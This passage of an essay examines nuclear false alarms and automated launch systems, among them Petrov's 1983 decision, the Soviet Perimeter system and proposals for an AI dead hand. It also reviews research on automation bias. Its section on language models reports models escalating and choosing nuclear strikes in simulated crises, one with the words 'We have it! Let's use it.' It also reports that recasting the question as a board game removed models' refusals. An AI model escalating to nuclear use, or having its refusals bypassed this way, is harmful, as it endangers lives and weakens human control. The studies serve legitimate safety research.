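Some details of Petrov's story changed from one interview to another. The PIR Center, a Russian research institute, points to his accounts of a red button, the grounds for his discharge and the operators who watched the satellites' pictures. The last matters most. In some interviews Petrov said that his orders forbade him to use what the operators saw, and in others that their failure to see any missiles helped him decide. The second version is possible because, according to Podvig, the satellites carried small extra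 telescopes that gave operators a separate view of the Earth. If Petrov used that view, he had a second piece of evidence as well as his own judgment.

The PIR Center's article is hostile to Petrov and relies heavily on one retired general, Vasily Lata. Lata said that the satellites were still on trial and were not part of the chain of decisions, but Podvig says they entered combat duty in 1982. If Lata is right, the alarm was less dangerous, but his account would also suit a military that had little wish to discuss it.

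### Whether Petrov prevented a war

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the popular account that Petrov's decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. RFE/RL writes, more specifically, that Petrov had orders to pass the warning to his superiors, who would have approved a counterstrike. This account is right only if the officers above him would have accepted the alarm, the leadership would have acted on it within minutes, and the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning.

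Petrov had no authority to launch anything. Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert up, but Petrov told TASS that he rang his command and reported that it was false. He could hardly have kept the alert secret, since the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically. The headquarters of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were all between his bunker and any decision to launch, and each could check the satellites' report against other information. When Petrov received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no such decision could rest on "a single source or a system". The mission had an interest in saying so, but the design of the system gives its claim some support.

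Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, argues that launch on warning was never the Soviet Union's main plan. Its satellites could not detect missiles from submarines, and its early radar network did not cover the approaches from the north and north-west. A country that meant to fire on warning would not have accepted these gaps. Soviet officers also expected hours or days of rising tension before a nuclear war, in which they could prepare their forces to survive. The Soviet Union planned mainly to retaliate after an attack, and was developing Perimeter for that purpose. Even if every headquarters had believed the alarm, the most likely result was a preliminary command to ready the forces, with a launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

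This view is better supported, but it describes plans and equipment, and leaders under pressure do not always follow plans. Yuri Andropov's government was preoccupied with the possibility of an American surprise attack. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, said the danger was that Soviet leaders would think, "The Americans may attack, so we better attack first". For leaders who believed that, the right-hand column of the table applies, where a single report already means a 9 per cent chance of war. If they had waited for radar confirmation, its absence could still have reassured them.

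Petrov's judgment probably did not decide between war and peace, but it did avoid adding a second error to the computer's. If he had confirmed the attack, the generals would have received both the computer's warning and his confirmation, and might have counted them as two sources even though he had no evidence except the warning.

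## Perimeter, the Soviet Dead Hand

The Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after an attack. If the first warheads killed the leaders and the General Staff, nobody could order a launch, and the surviving missiles might stay in their silos. Perimeter, which entered service around 1985, could send the launch order without Moscow. It combined sensors for nuclear explosions, a check on whether the leadership was still in contact, and rockets that would broadcast launch codes as they flew over the missile fields. Writers still disagree about how much of the decision it left to the officers in its bunker.

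### The leaders as the weak point

A decapitating strike kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. It threatened Soviet plans more than the loss of missiles did, because the plans could work with most of the missiles gone, provided someone could order the rest to fire. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, traces those plans to the late 1960s, when a high-level commission recommended that the country prepare to absorb an attack and then retaliate. One Soviet document he cites assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

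In December 1992, General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, described the timing of a response to a missile attack to an American interviewer (Hines and Mishulovich, *Summary of Interview*). He said commanders would not consider an attack confirmed until radars had plotted the incoming missiles' paths, about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the Soviet missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready.

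14 minutes − 13 seconds − 60 seconds ≈ 12 minutes 47 seconds for a decision

Korobushin thought this was more than enough. But in the early 1980s the United States was deploying Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. Soviet leaders feared that one could destroy Moscow in six minutes, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who joined Korobushin's interview, reasoned that the Pershings must be meant for the leadership, because most Soviet missiles were out of their range.

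The leaders were also poorly suited to making a decision within minutes. When officers asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button during a 1972 exercise, he "trembled" and asked whether it was definitely an exercise. The account, in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), comes from a general who was in the room. Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country when engineers tested Perimeter in 1984, spent much of his tenure in hospital.

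### From activation to launch

Podvig writes that Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leaders first had to send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for such an order and authorised at least one reserve command post to issue it under certain conditions. Podvig thinks the threshold for sending the preliminary command was not prohibitively high, because it launched nothing by itself.

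*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave Western readers an early and detailed description of how Perimeter would operate. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials confirmed key details. In his account, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, so the station can then order a launch without further help. Later accounts use different terms but describe much the same sequence.

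| Step | What happens | Whose action it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The leadership switches the system on in a crisis | Leaders in Moscow |
| Detection | Sensors register the shock, light, radiation or air pressure of nuclear explosions | Nobody |
| Contact check | The equipment tests the lines to the General Staff, and goes no further if they work | Nobody |
| Transfer | Authority to launch passes to a bunker | Nobody |
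| Launch order | The command rockets take off | Disputed |
| Broadcast | The rockets transmit launch codes, and the nuclear missiles fire | Nobody |

The command rockets carried radio transmitters. According to Blair, they were kept in silos or on mobile launchers up to 600 miles from the station, which would signal them through a buried low-frequency antenna. The rockets would fly for about half an hour on paths that crossed all the Soviet missile fields, sending the launch order directly to the missiles.

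The crews at the silos therefore had no part in the launch. Beudot, drawing on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), explains why planners might have wanted this. In exercises, many officers who received a launch order called headquarters to confirm it was genuine. Once, when an alert went out by accident, all but one of the officers either called back or did nothing. The command rockets removed this hesitation, which had made retaliation less certain but had also been a check on mistaken orders.

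The United States had similar rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, but somebody had to actively decide to use them, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. Perimeter differed in the steps before launch.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair later learned that it was a rehearsal of Perimeter. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent the activating message to the station near Moscow. The station ordered a command rocket to launch from the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed the launch order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which flew from its silo towards Kamchatka. Since a command rocket flies for only about 30 minutes, the SS-18 must have launched at least ten minutes after receiving the order,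 unless one of Blair's figures is approximate.

The exercise showed that the chain of radio links could fire a missile, but it could not show how the sensors would respond to a real attack or how officers would behave if they believed their government was dead.

### What the officers in the bunker could decide

Hoffman describes duty officers working from a short checklist in a deep, spherical bunker. They had to confirm that the leadership had given permission in advance, that contact with political and military leaders had failed, and that sensors showed nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If all three were true, they could launch the command rockets. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for *Wired* the same year, similarly said in a radio interview that the ability to launch would pass to "some junior official in a bunker" (KPBS transcript, 2009).

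Two Soviet insiders had long before contradicted each other on whether the system had an automatic trigger. Korobushin told the American interviewer John Hines that light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger it, and that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed such a trigger. According to Surikov, two senior officials approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. The trigger "was never realized", according to the record of the conversation in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

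| Source | What people in the bunker do |
|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Nothing |
| Blair, 1993 | A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" |
| Surikov, 1993 | Does not say, but the automatic trigger never entered service |
| Hoffman, 2009 | Officers check three conditions and may then launch |
| Thompson, 2009 | A junior official gains the ability to launch |
| Podvig, 2025 | Someone still has to assess the situation, with an unknown degree of freedom |

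Surikov is the more convincing of the two insiders, because an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design and because he named the people involved. General Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff adviser on doctrine, also said that the Soviet Union had explored automatic systems and stopped developing them as "too dangerous and unreliable". But according to Burr and Savranskaya, several of the officials Hines's team interviewed said that the automatic trigger was in place and would be switched on only in a crisis. Korobushin may have described a design he knew well as if it were the finished system, or he may have known something that Surikov did not. Hines's records of both conversations are based on notes, so a misunderstanding is also possible.

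Hoffman and Surikov both say that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. A 2009 Daily Kos account, which lists the same three conditions as Hoffman, reserves the name "Dead Hand" for that version and says the planners "backed off, because even they thought it was too risky". Podvig, drawing on Soviet documents, describes a 1980s idea to switch to automatic launch during a "threatening period" and tell the enemy so. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way.

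The later writers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all drew on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had helped build Perimeter. He talked at length to Thompson, as ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reports. Hoffman quotes him, and Podvig relies on his book for much of the command procedure. Yarynich took a risk by speaking, which counts in his favour, but someone who had worked on the system would also want to believe that it contained a human safeguard. The documents and Surikov's testimony matter because they do not depend on him.

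Blair's account may be closer to Hoffman's than it first appears. In Blair's version, the rockets would presumably stay on the ground if the team didn't carry out its mechanical procedures, so the team was formally in the loop. The disagreement is about whether it was their place to refuse. Yarynich called the crew a "last layer of sanity" and thought officers might ask what the point of launching was "if half the globe is already wiped out". Hoffman suspected that a well-drilled crew "would naturally push the button".

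Hoffman's suspicion fits what happened in the Patriot batteries, where crews did what they had been trained to do. The checklist covered only the switch, the silent lines and the sensors. An officer who found all three conditions met would have needed a reason from outside the checklist to refuse, and one would have been hard to find in a sealed bunker with dead telephone lines. Unlike a sensor, he could still have refused on moral grounds, but that would have been a judgment about whether revenge was worthwhile. It would not have corrected a mistake about whether an attack had taken place.

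### The case that Perimeter made the world safer

Thompson argues that the system's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who believes an attack will wipe out any chance of retaliation has to act on the first warning, even if the radar has picked up a flock of geese. With Perimeter in place, he can wait to find out whether the attack is real. "My sense is that overall, it made us safer," Thompson said.

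A simple model shows when this would work. Suppose that a leader thinks an alarm has a probability *p* of being real, and that waiting through a real attack carries a chance *d* of losing the ability to retaliate. Suppose also that he would regret failing to retaliate exactly as much as starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching at once looks better to him if

*p* × *d* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *d*)

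| Chance that waiting forfeits retaliation | The leader launches at once if he thinks the attack is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 56% |
| 40% | 71% |
| 5% | 95% |

In the invented example in the previous section, an alarm during a severe crisis had a 91 per cent chance of being real once two independent sensors agreed. A leader in the bottom row would wait on that evidence, while one in the top row would launch and, about one time in eleven, start a war over a false alarm. Perimeter could move a leader from the top row to the bottom one, but only if he had been inclined to launch early and trusted the system to work after an attack. A leader who cared little about retaliation would wait even without Perimeter.

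The main question is therefore whether Soviet leaders had been inclined to launch early, and the sources disagree. Beudot treats launch on warning as Soviet policy before Perimeter. Korobushin said the main aim had been to launch as soon as the country detected an attack. Surikov said the basic posture was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed people did not believe Soviet communications and missiles would survive an attack. Podvig, by contrast, finds that planners considered launch on warning in the 1960s and rejected it. Burr and Savranskaya report that Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, forbade officials even to discuss it.

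If Podvig is right, Perimeter protected an existing plan to wait before retaliating, so its added calming effect was small. Perimeter could have had a much larger effect if Surikov is right, but leaders who distrusted all their communications had little reason to trust Perimeter's. Thompson's argument applies best to leaders between these extremes, who worried about losing the chance to retaliate but believed that Perimeter would preserve it.

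No leader is known to have waited because of Perimeter, either. The false alarm of September 1983 came more than a year before the test. The system existed when Russian radar operators misread a Norwegian rocket in 1995, but Forden attributed the outcome to what the warning satellites would have shown, not to Perimeter.

On Thompson's account, Perimeter automated the last steps of a launch so that the people at the start of the process could take their time. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, presents Perimeter as a prime example of the perceived need for speed and the appeal of automation. That description fits the last few steps, which were fast, but misses the purpose Thompson describes.

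### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because Moscow has not yet told anyone about it. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes Perimeter as satire coming closer to reality. The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, and George Shultz, the US secretary of state when it entered service, did not know about it.

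Thompson offers three explanations for the secrecy. The Soviet military was so secretive that it did not tell even its own arms negotiators, the United States might have found a way to disable or trick a system it knew about, and a device meant to calm Soviet leaders did not need an American audience. The third fits the rest of his argument, but it implies that Perimeter did nothing to discourage a decapitating strike while it remained secret. An American planner could have wrongly believed that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation, because nobody had told him about the system. The Soviet officials who wanted to announce an automatic mode had evidently seen this problem.

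Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on deterrence, claim without giving evidence that once Washington knew about Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. If this is true, it suggests that the Soviet Union could have gained more protection from the system by revealing it earlier.

### What could have gone wrong

When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin answered that it was switched off and that commanders would activate it only in a crisis. Keeping it off reduces the hours in which an accident could happen, but doesn't help during a crisis, when people make the most mistakes and expect the worst. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was "impossible to know" but clearly higher in a crisis.

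The limit "only in a crisis" is also looser than it sounds. In the same interview, Kataev said that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period", with staff on duty every night. If Perimeter had been ready then, officials who thought this way might have left it on for months. Accounts of its normal state also conflict. Thompson understood that it was not on hair-trigger alert, while Blair wrote in 1993 that the Russians kept it "on combat alert at all times". Both could be right if crews stood ready but nobody had activated the system.

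An earthquake alone should not have met the conditions, because it shakes the ground without producing a flash or radiation and does not usually cut off communication with the government. The safeguard depends on the conditions failing independently. As with the agreement between the two Patriot batteries near Karbala, it offers little protection if one event can both trigger the sensors and cut the communication lines.

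A single nuclear explosion in Moscow could do both. It might come from an accident, one missile fired by a rogue commander, or a country other than the United States. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for one explosion, assuming it was an accident. But if that explosion killed them, the choice would pass to officers. Their checklist, as Hoffman reports it, did not include how many warheads had landed or who had sent them, so it would not have helped them recognize a case where the leaders might have wanted restraint.

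Lost contact is weak evidence that the leadership is dead. In a war, cables break and radios fail, and a leader who has survived may be trying to arrange a ceasefire when the bunker loses touch with him. A missing IFF reply was weak evidence for the crew of the Gettysburg for much the same reason.

One of the Soviet designers told Podvig that they had aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No programme of tests could have confirmed a probability that low.

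### The proposal for an American dead hand

The United States met the threat of decapitation mainly by spreading authority among people. During the Cold War it kept a command post in the air around the clock, so that somebody could respond if Washington was destroyed. According to Blair, presidents also gave senior commanders advance authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions were nearly the same. Blair disliked both arrangements and wanted the president to revoke the advance authority.

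Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the old arrangements were becoming too slow. New Russian and Chinese weapons are harder to detect, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes between launch and impact. They considered building forces better able to survive a first strike, attacking first on good intelligence, and placing American missiles close enough to put rivals under the same time pressure. They found drawbacks in all three and added a fourth option, an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the launch.

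They acknowledged that this would go well beyond Perimeter, since "the system itself would determine the response based on its own assessment". The difference matters more than their article allows, because the American proposal borrows Perimeter's name but removes its best feature, which was that it waited. Perimeter's conditions included nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, so the test data of 1979, the faulty chip of 1980 and the sunlit clouds of 1983 could not have met them. An AI that acted on an incoming attack would have to judge that kind of evidence.

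They have a serious argument. A president who has six minutes to respond, and spends some of them waking up and joining a call, is hardly deciding anything. A response chosen calmly a year earlier might be wiser than one chosen in panic, and a rival who expected a guaranteed response might be less likely to attack. But a choice made a year earlier can't account for what has happened since, and a guaranteed response is useful only if the assessment that triggers it is right.

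Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but that a nuclear conflict offers no such practice. They wrote that AI's "failures are numerous" and thought it would relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". Their primary concern, they wrote, was the shrinking time for decisions rather than whether anyone built the system. The lack of examples is worse than they suggest, because every nuclear alarm on record has been false. Engineers would have to invent the attacks used to train the software.

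The argument from speed is also weaker here than in missile defence. A Patriot battery that fires ten seconds sooner may stop the missile, but a retaliatory launch does not stop missiles already in the air, so its speed protects people only by discouraging the attack. To be deterred, a rival has to believe that retaliation will come, but it need not come within six minutes. Missile submarines at sea, which Lowther and McGiffin do not consider when they discuss surviving a first strike, could retaliate hours later. Submarines still need an order, but a line of successors in scattered places can give one without software that assesses an attack.

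Less than a month after the proposal appeared, O’Brien (2019) replied in the same publication with *Whither Skynet?*, arguing that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

### Perimeter today and the promises of human control

Perimeter has outlived the Soviet Union. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, a retired general of Russia's missile forces, who said it still worked and had been improved. Once kept secret, the system now features in public threats. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, reminded Donald Trump in an online quarrel how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. Medvedev did not claim that anyone had activated the system, but the effect of such a threat still depends on the other side's guesses about how it works.

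Other nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty or provides for inspections, and Russia did not join either one.

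In its annual defence act of December 2024, the US Congress adopted a related principle, making it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision is a statement of policy and carries no penalties. A stricter 2023 bill would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

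Perimeter is a good test of what such wording excludes. The Lima formula would rule out the automatic trigger that Akhromeev rejected, but it would arguably allow Hoffman's version, in which officers follow a checklist, even if they had no practical freedom to refuse. Hawley made the same complaint about Patriot, where officials treated a "warm body" at the console as human control. The scheme Lowther and McGiffin described might also comply, because the president could be said to have made the decision in advance. The American policy would be harder to satisfy because it requires a person to act both when a president makes the decision and when it is carried out.

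## Experiments on people and AI models that judge alarms

Accident investigators study cases in which a human check failed. They rarely have records of cases in which an operator correctly doubted the machine, so readers cannot tell from their reports how often human checks fail. Experimenters can measure this by giving many people the same wrong advice and counting how many accept it.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

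Psychologists such as Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka have studied automation bias since the 1990s. They distinguish errors of commission, in which an operator follows wrong advice from the machine, from errors of omission, in which an operator does nothing because the machine gave no alert. The crew that fired on the British Tornado made an error of commission.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People seem to check a machine less when it performs better.

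Many early experiments were small and tested only Americans, often pilots. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

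People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. The table lists the main influences when the adviser was an AI.

| Influence | Effect on how often people changed their answer |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and experience of AI | 20% among those with least, 25% in the middle, 16% among those with most |
| Practice score | Over 25% among those who got every picture wrong, 18% among those who got all five right |
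| Harder rounds | 3.5 percentage points more often |
| AI described as extensively tested | 1.7 percentage points more often |

People who knew a little about AI relied on it more than those who knew nothing or a lot. The harder rounds gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since about half of the advice was right. Most participants were also close to guessing. They correctly identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft on average, and tossing a coin would have given 2.5. Because a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, the experiment is better evidence of what makes people defer to a machine than of how much harm deferring does.

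### West Point cadets against the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their errors with those of 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough detail to check the advice.

When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one in 8.3 per cent of rounds, against 18.2 per cent for the public. Both figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. As a share of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the rates were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent.

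These rates cover only people who abandoned a correct answer because of the machine's advice. A human check also fails when the person independently makes the same mistake as the machine. The practice scores, 77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for the public, allow a rough estimate of how often that happens.

| When the AI's advice is wrong | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The person's first answer is wrong too | 23% | 48% |
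| The person starts with the right answer and gives it up | 8% | 18% |
| The check fails | 31% | 66% |

The estimate assumes that people were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, which probably overstates their accuracy. Even so, about 25 points of the 35-point gap between the two groups come from the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft, and about ten from their resistance to bad advice. Teaching operators to distrust a machine may therefore help less than teaching them to do the task well themselves.

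Cadets also paid more attention than the public to what the experimenters told them about the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when told that it had not, while the description made little difference to the public. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate, but Patriot's crews trusted their system too much after the Army had tested it for years.

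Kahn and colleagues think military education and lessons about AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets already knew more about AI than the public sample. They all attended an American academy, whereas that sample came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common.

The study also reports that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice from a machine, in about 44 per cent of rounds. This figure is doubtful because the study counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who was right, received the same answer from the AI and kept it apparently counts as having rejected the advice. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and 44 per cent of all rounds carried AI advice, which gives about 519 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it must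 include nearly all the rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start.

The paper's historical example of aversion is also wrong. It states that Aegis identified Iran Air 655 as an airliner and that the crew of the Vincennes rejected the identification, but Aegis did not identify types of aircraft.

Real crews could do worse than the cadets for two reasons. The cadets chose an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a missile crew usually sees the computer's label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while a real system may be right for months, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people check least when a system has been that reliable.

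Kahn and colleagues tested cadets rather than serving soldiers, and want similar tests of sergeants and mid-career officers. They describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier surveys of military groups had mostly asked about attitudes. According to Kahn and colleagues, some of these groups trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about how the military should use and oversee it.

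### Language models in simulated crises

Most experiments on AI judgment in this field use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers usually put a model in charge of an imaginary country and record how far it escalates a crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one model run eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three starting scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for 150 games in all. Every model escalated at the start, even when the game began without a conflict, and none de-escalated significantly afterwards.

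The four models trained with human feedback to be safer rarely launched nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none, while strikes made up between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A version of GPT-4 without this training once explained a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Strikes made up about 7 per cent of its actions.

A year later Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. They added an instruction of fewer than 50 words asking the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and the model no longer launched nuclear strikes. Making the model's choice of words less random reduced the score by 48 per cent.

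They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But if a short instruction can halve escalation, a careless or hostile one might increase it just as easily. A lower score also doesn't necessarily show better judgment. The game did not measure whether the countries achieved any goal besides avoiding escalation, so a country that never defended itself would have scored very well.

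### Why the same model can look peaceful or reckless

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer contests between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, and on each turn both sides chose at the same time from 30 options. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random "accidents" made its already extreme choices more severe. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

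The rules encouraged this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. Escalation was therefore often a good strategy, and the 95 per cent figure reflects the game's rules as much as the models themselves.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained and lost every contest with another model. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three quarters of its contests. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the storylines. But anyone judging a missile alarm has a deadline, so a model's behaviour in tests without one may be a poor guide to what it would do.

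Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to choose a single move as advisers to a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt stated that the leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. In a version where the country would win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With the prompt still in English, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English, more than double the rate without that instruction, and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

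Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. This framing removed the refusals, which are a kind of restraint.

The largest of these studies found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models in thousands of variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. The models' choices also depended on the country they were advising. Across all models, nuclear threats and use together made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies rather than bias in the models.

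GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests while keeping the model the same.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| One question about a crisis, with five possible answers (Jensen and colleagues) | Under 2% of answers |
| A long game with no deadline (Payne) | 17% of games |
| A game with a deadline (Payne) | Every game |
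| The last move of a game, with no possible retaliation (Touchent) | 93 to 100% of runs |

Part of the gap between the answers and the games is a matter of counting. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, it would occur in

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent of games

Even a low rate per answer can be alarming for a system that makes decisions all day. The rest of the gap comes from how the researchers set up the tests, including the goals, deadlines and risk of retaliation. A model's "nuclear launch rate" therefore means little without the prompt that produced it.

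### Whether AI models judge better than people

Most existing comparisons favour people over AI models. Rivera and colleagues noted that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than the models they tested. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues write only that the models in that study "can be more aggressive", and note that its players had no nuclear options.

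Newer models have also shown restraint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use nuclear weapons in the benchmark, and two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns without firing one. In Touchent's English tests, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched unless its side would otherwise lose. None of the three 2026 studies gave people the same task, so it is unknown whether people would have been calmer or much more aggressive.

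Models change too quickly for these comparisons to last. Payne's study, published in February 2026, used Claude Sonnet 4, and by August the other two studies were using versions 4.5 and 4.6. The experiments also lack real stakes, because nobody is harmed when a player loses a simulated city or a cadet misidentifies a drawing of an aircraft. Fear might make a real officer more careful or less able to think. A language model may not experience fear, but its answers can still change when a prompt describes a threat to the country's survival. Adding such a sentence, along with one that raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, made DeepSeek-V3.2 choose nuclear threats or nuclear use 8 percentage points more often.

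The crisis games also leave out the decision Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983, which was whether the missiles on his screen were real. The models had to decide what to do in a crisis, and the games measured their willingness to escalate. The accidents in Payne's games come closest to Petrov's problem, because a player could not tell whether a rival had escalated by mistake, but they tested how well a model judges an opponent's intentions rather than sensor data. The aircraft experiments did have right and wrong answers, but they measured people's accuracy, and the "AI" advising them was a script that gave advice at random. Neither kind of study measures how accurately a real AI model judges an alarm.

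A more useful test would give trained crews and AI models the same sensor records, with a few real attacks hidden among thousands of harmless tracks, and count both false and missed engagements. It would also have to give the models each case several times, because their answers can vary. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, the models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

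## Golden Dome and the present rules on automatic weapons

Golden Dome, an American plan for a shield against long-range missiles, is the nearest thing today to a large defence that may have to fire without a person approving each shot. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025 and asked for interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile while its engines were still burning. The constellation of interceptors does not exist yet, as Scoles notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, so its builders can still choose how much of the firing decision to leave to software.

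### How long a person would have

The engines of a long-range missile burn for three to five minutes, a period called the boost phase. A missile fired from North Korea would then coast through space for another 20 to 30 minutes before its warhead fell on the United States. The interceptors in Alaska and California that now protect the American mainland target the coasting phase. This gives officers some minutes to think, but by then the warhead may be flying among decoys. A hit during the boost phase can stop the missile before it releases its warhead or any decoys. Ships, aircraft and ground batteries often cannot get close enough to the launch site to do this, so planners want interceptors in orbit.

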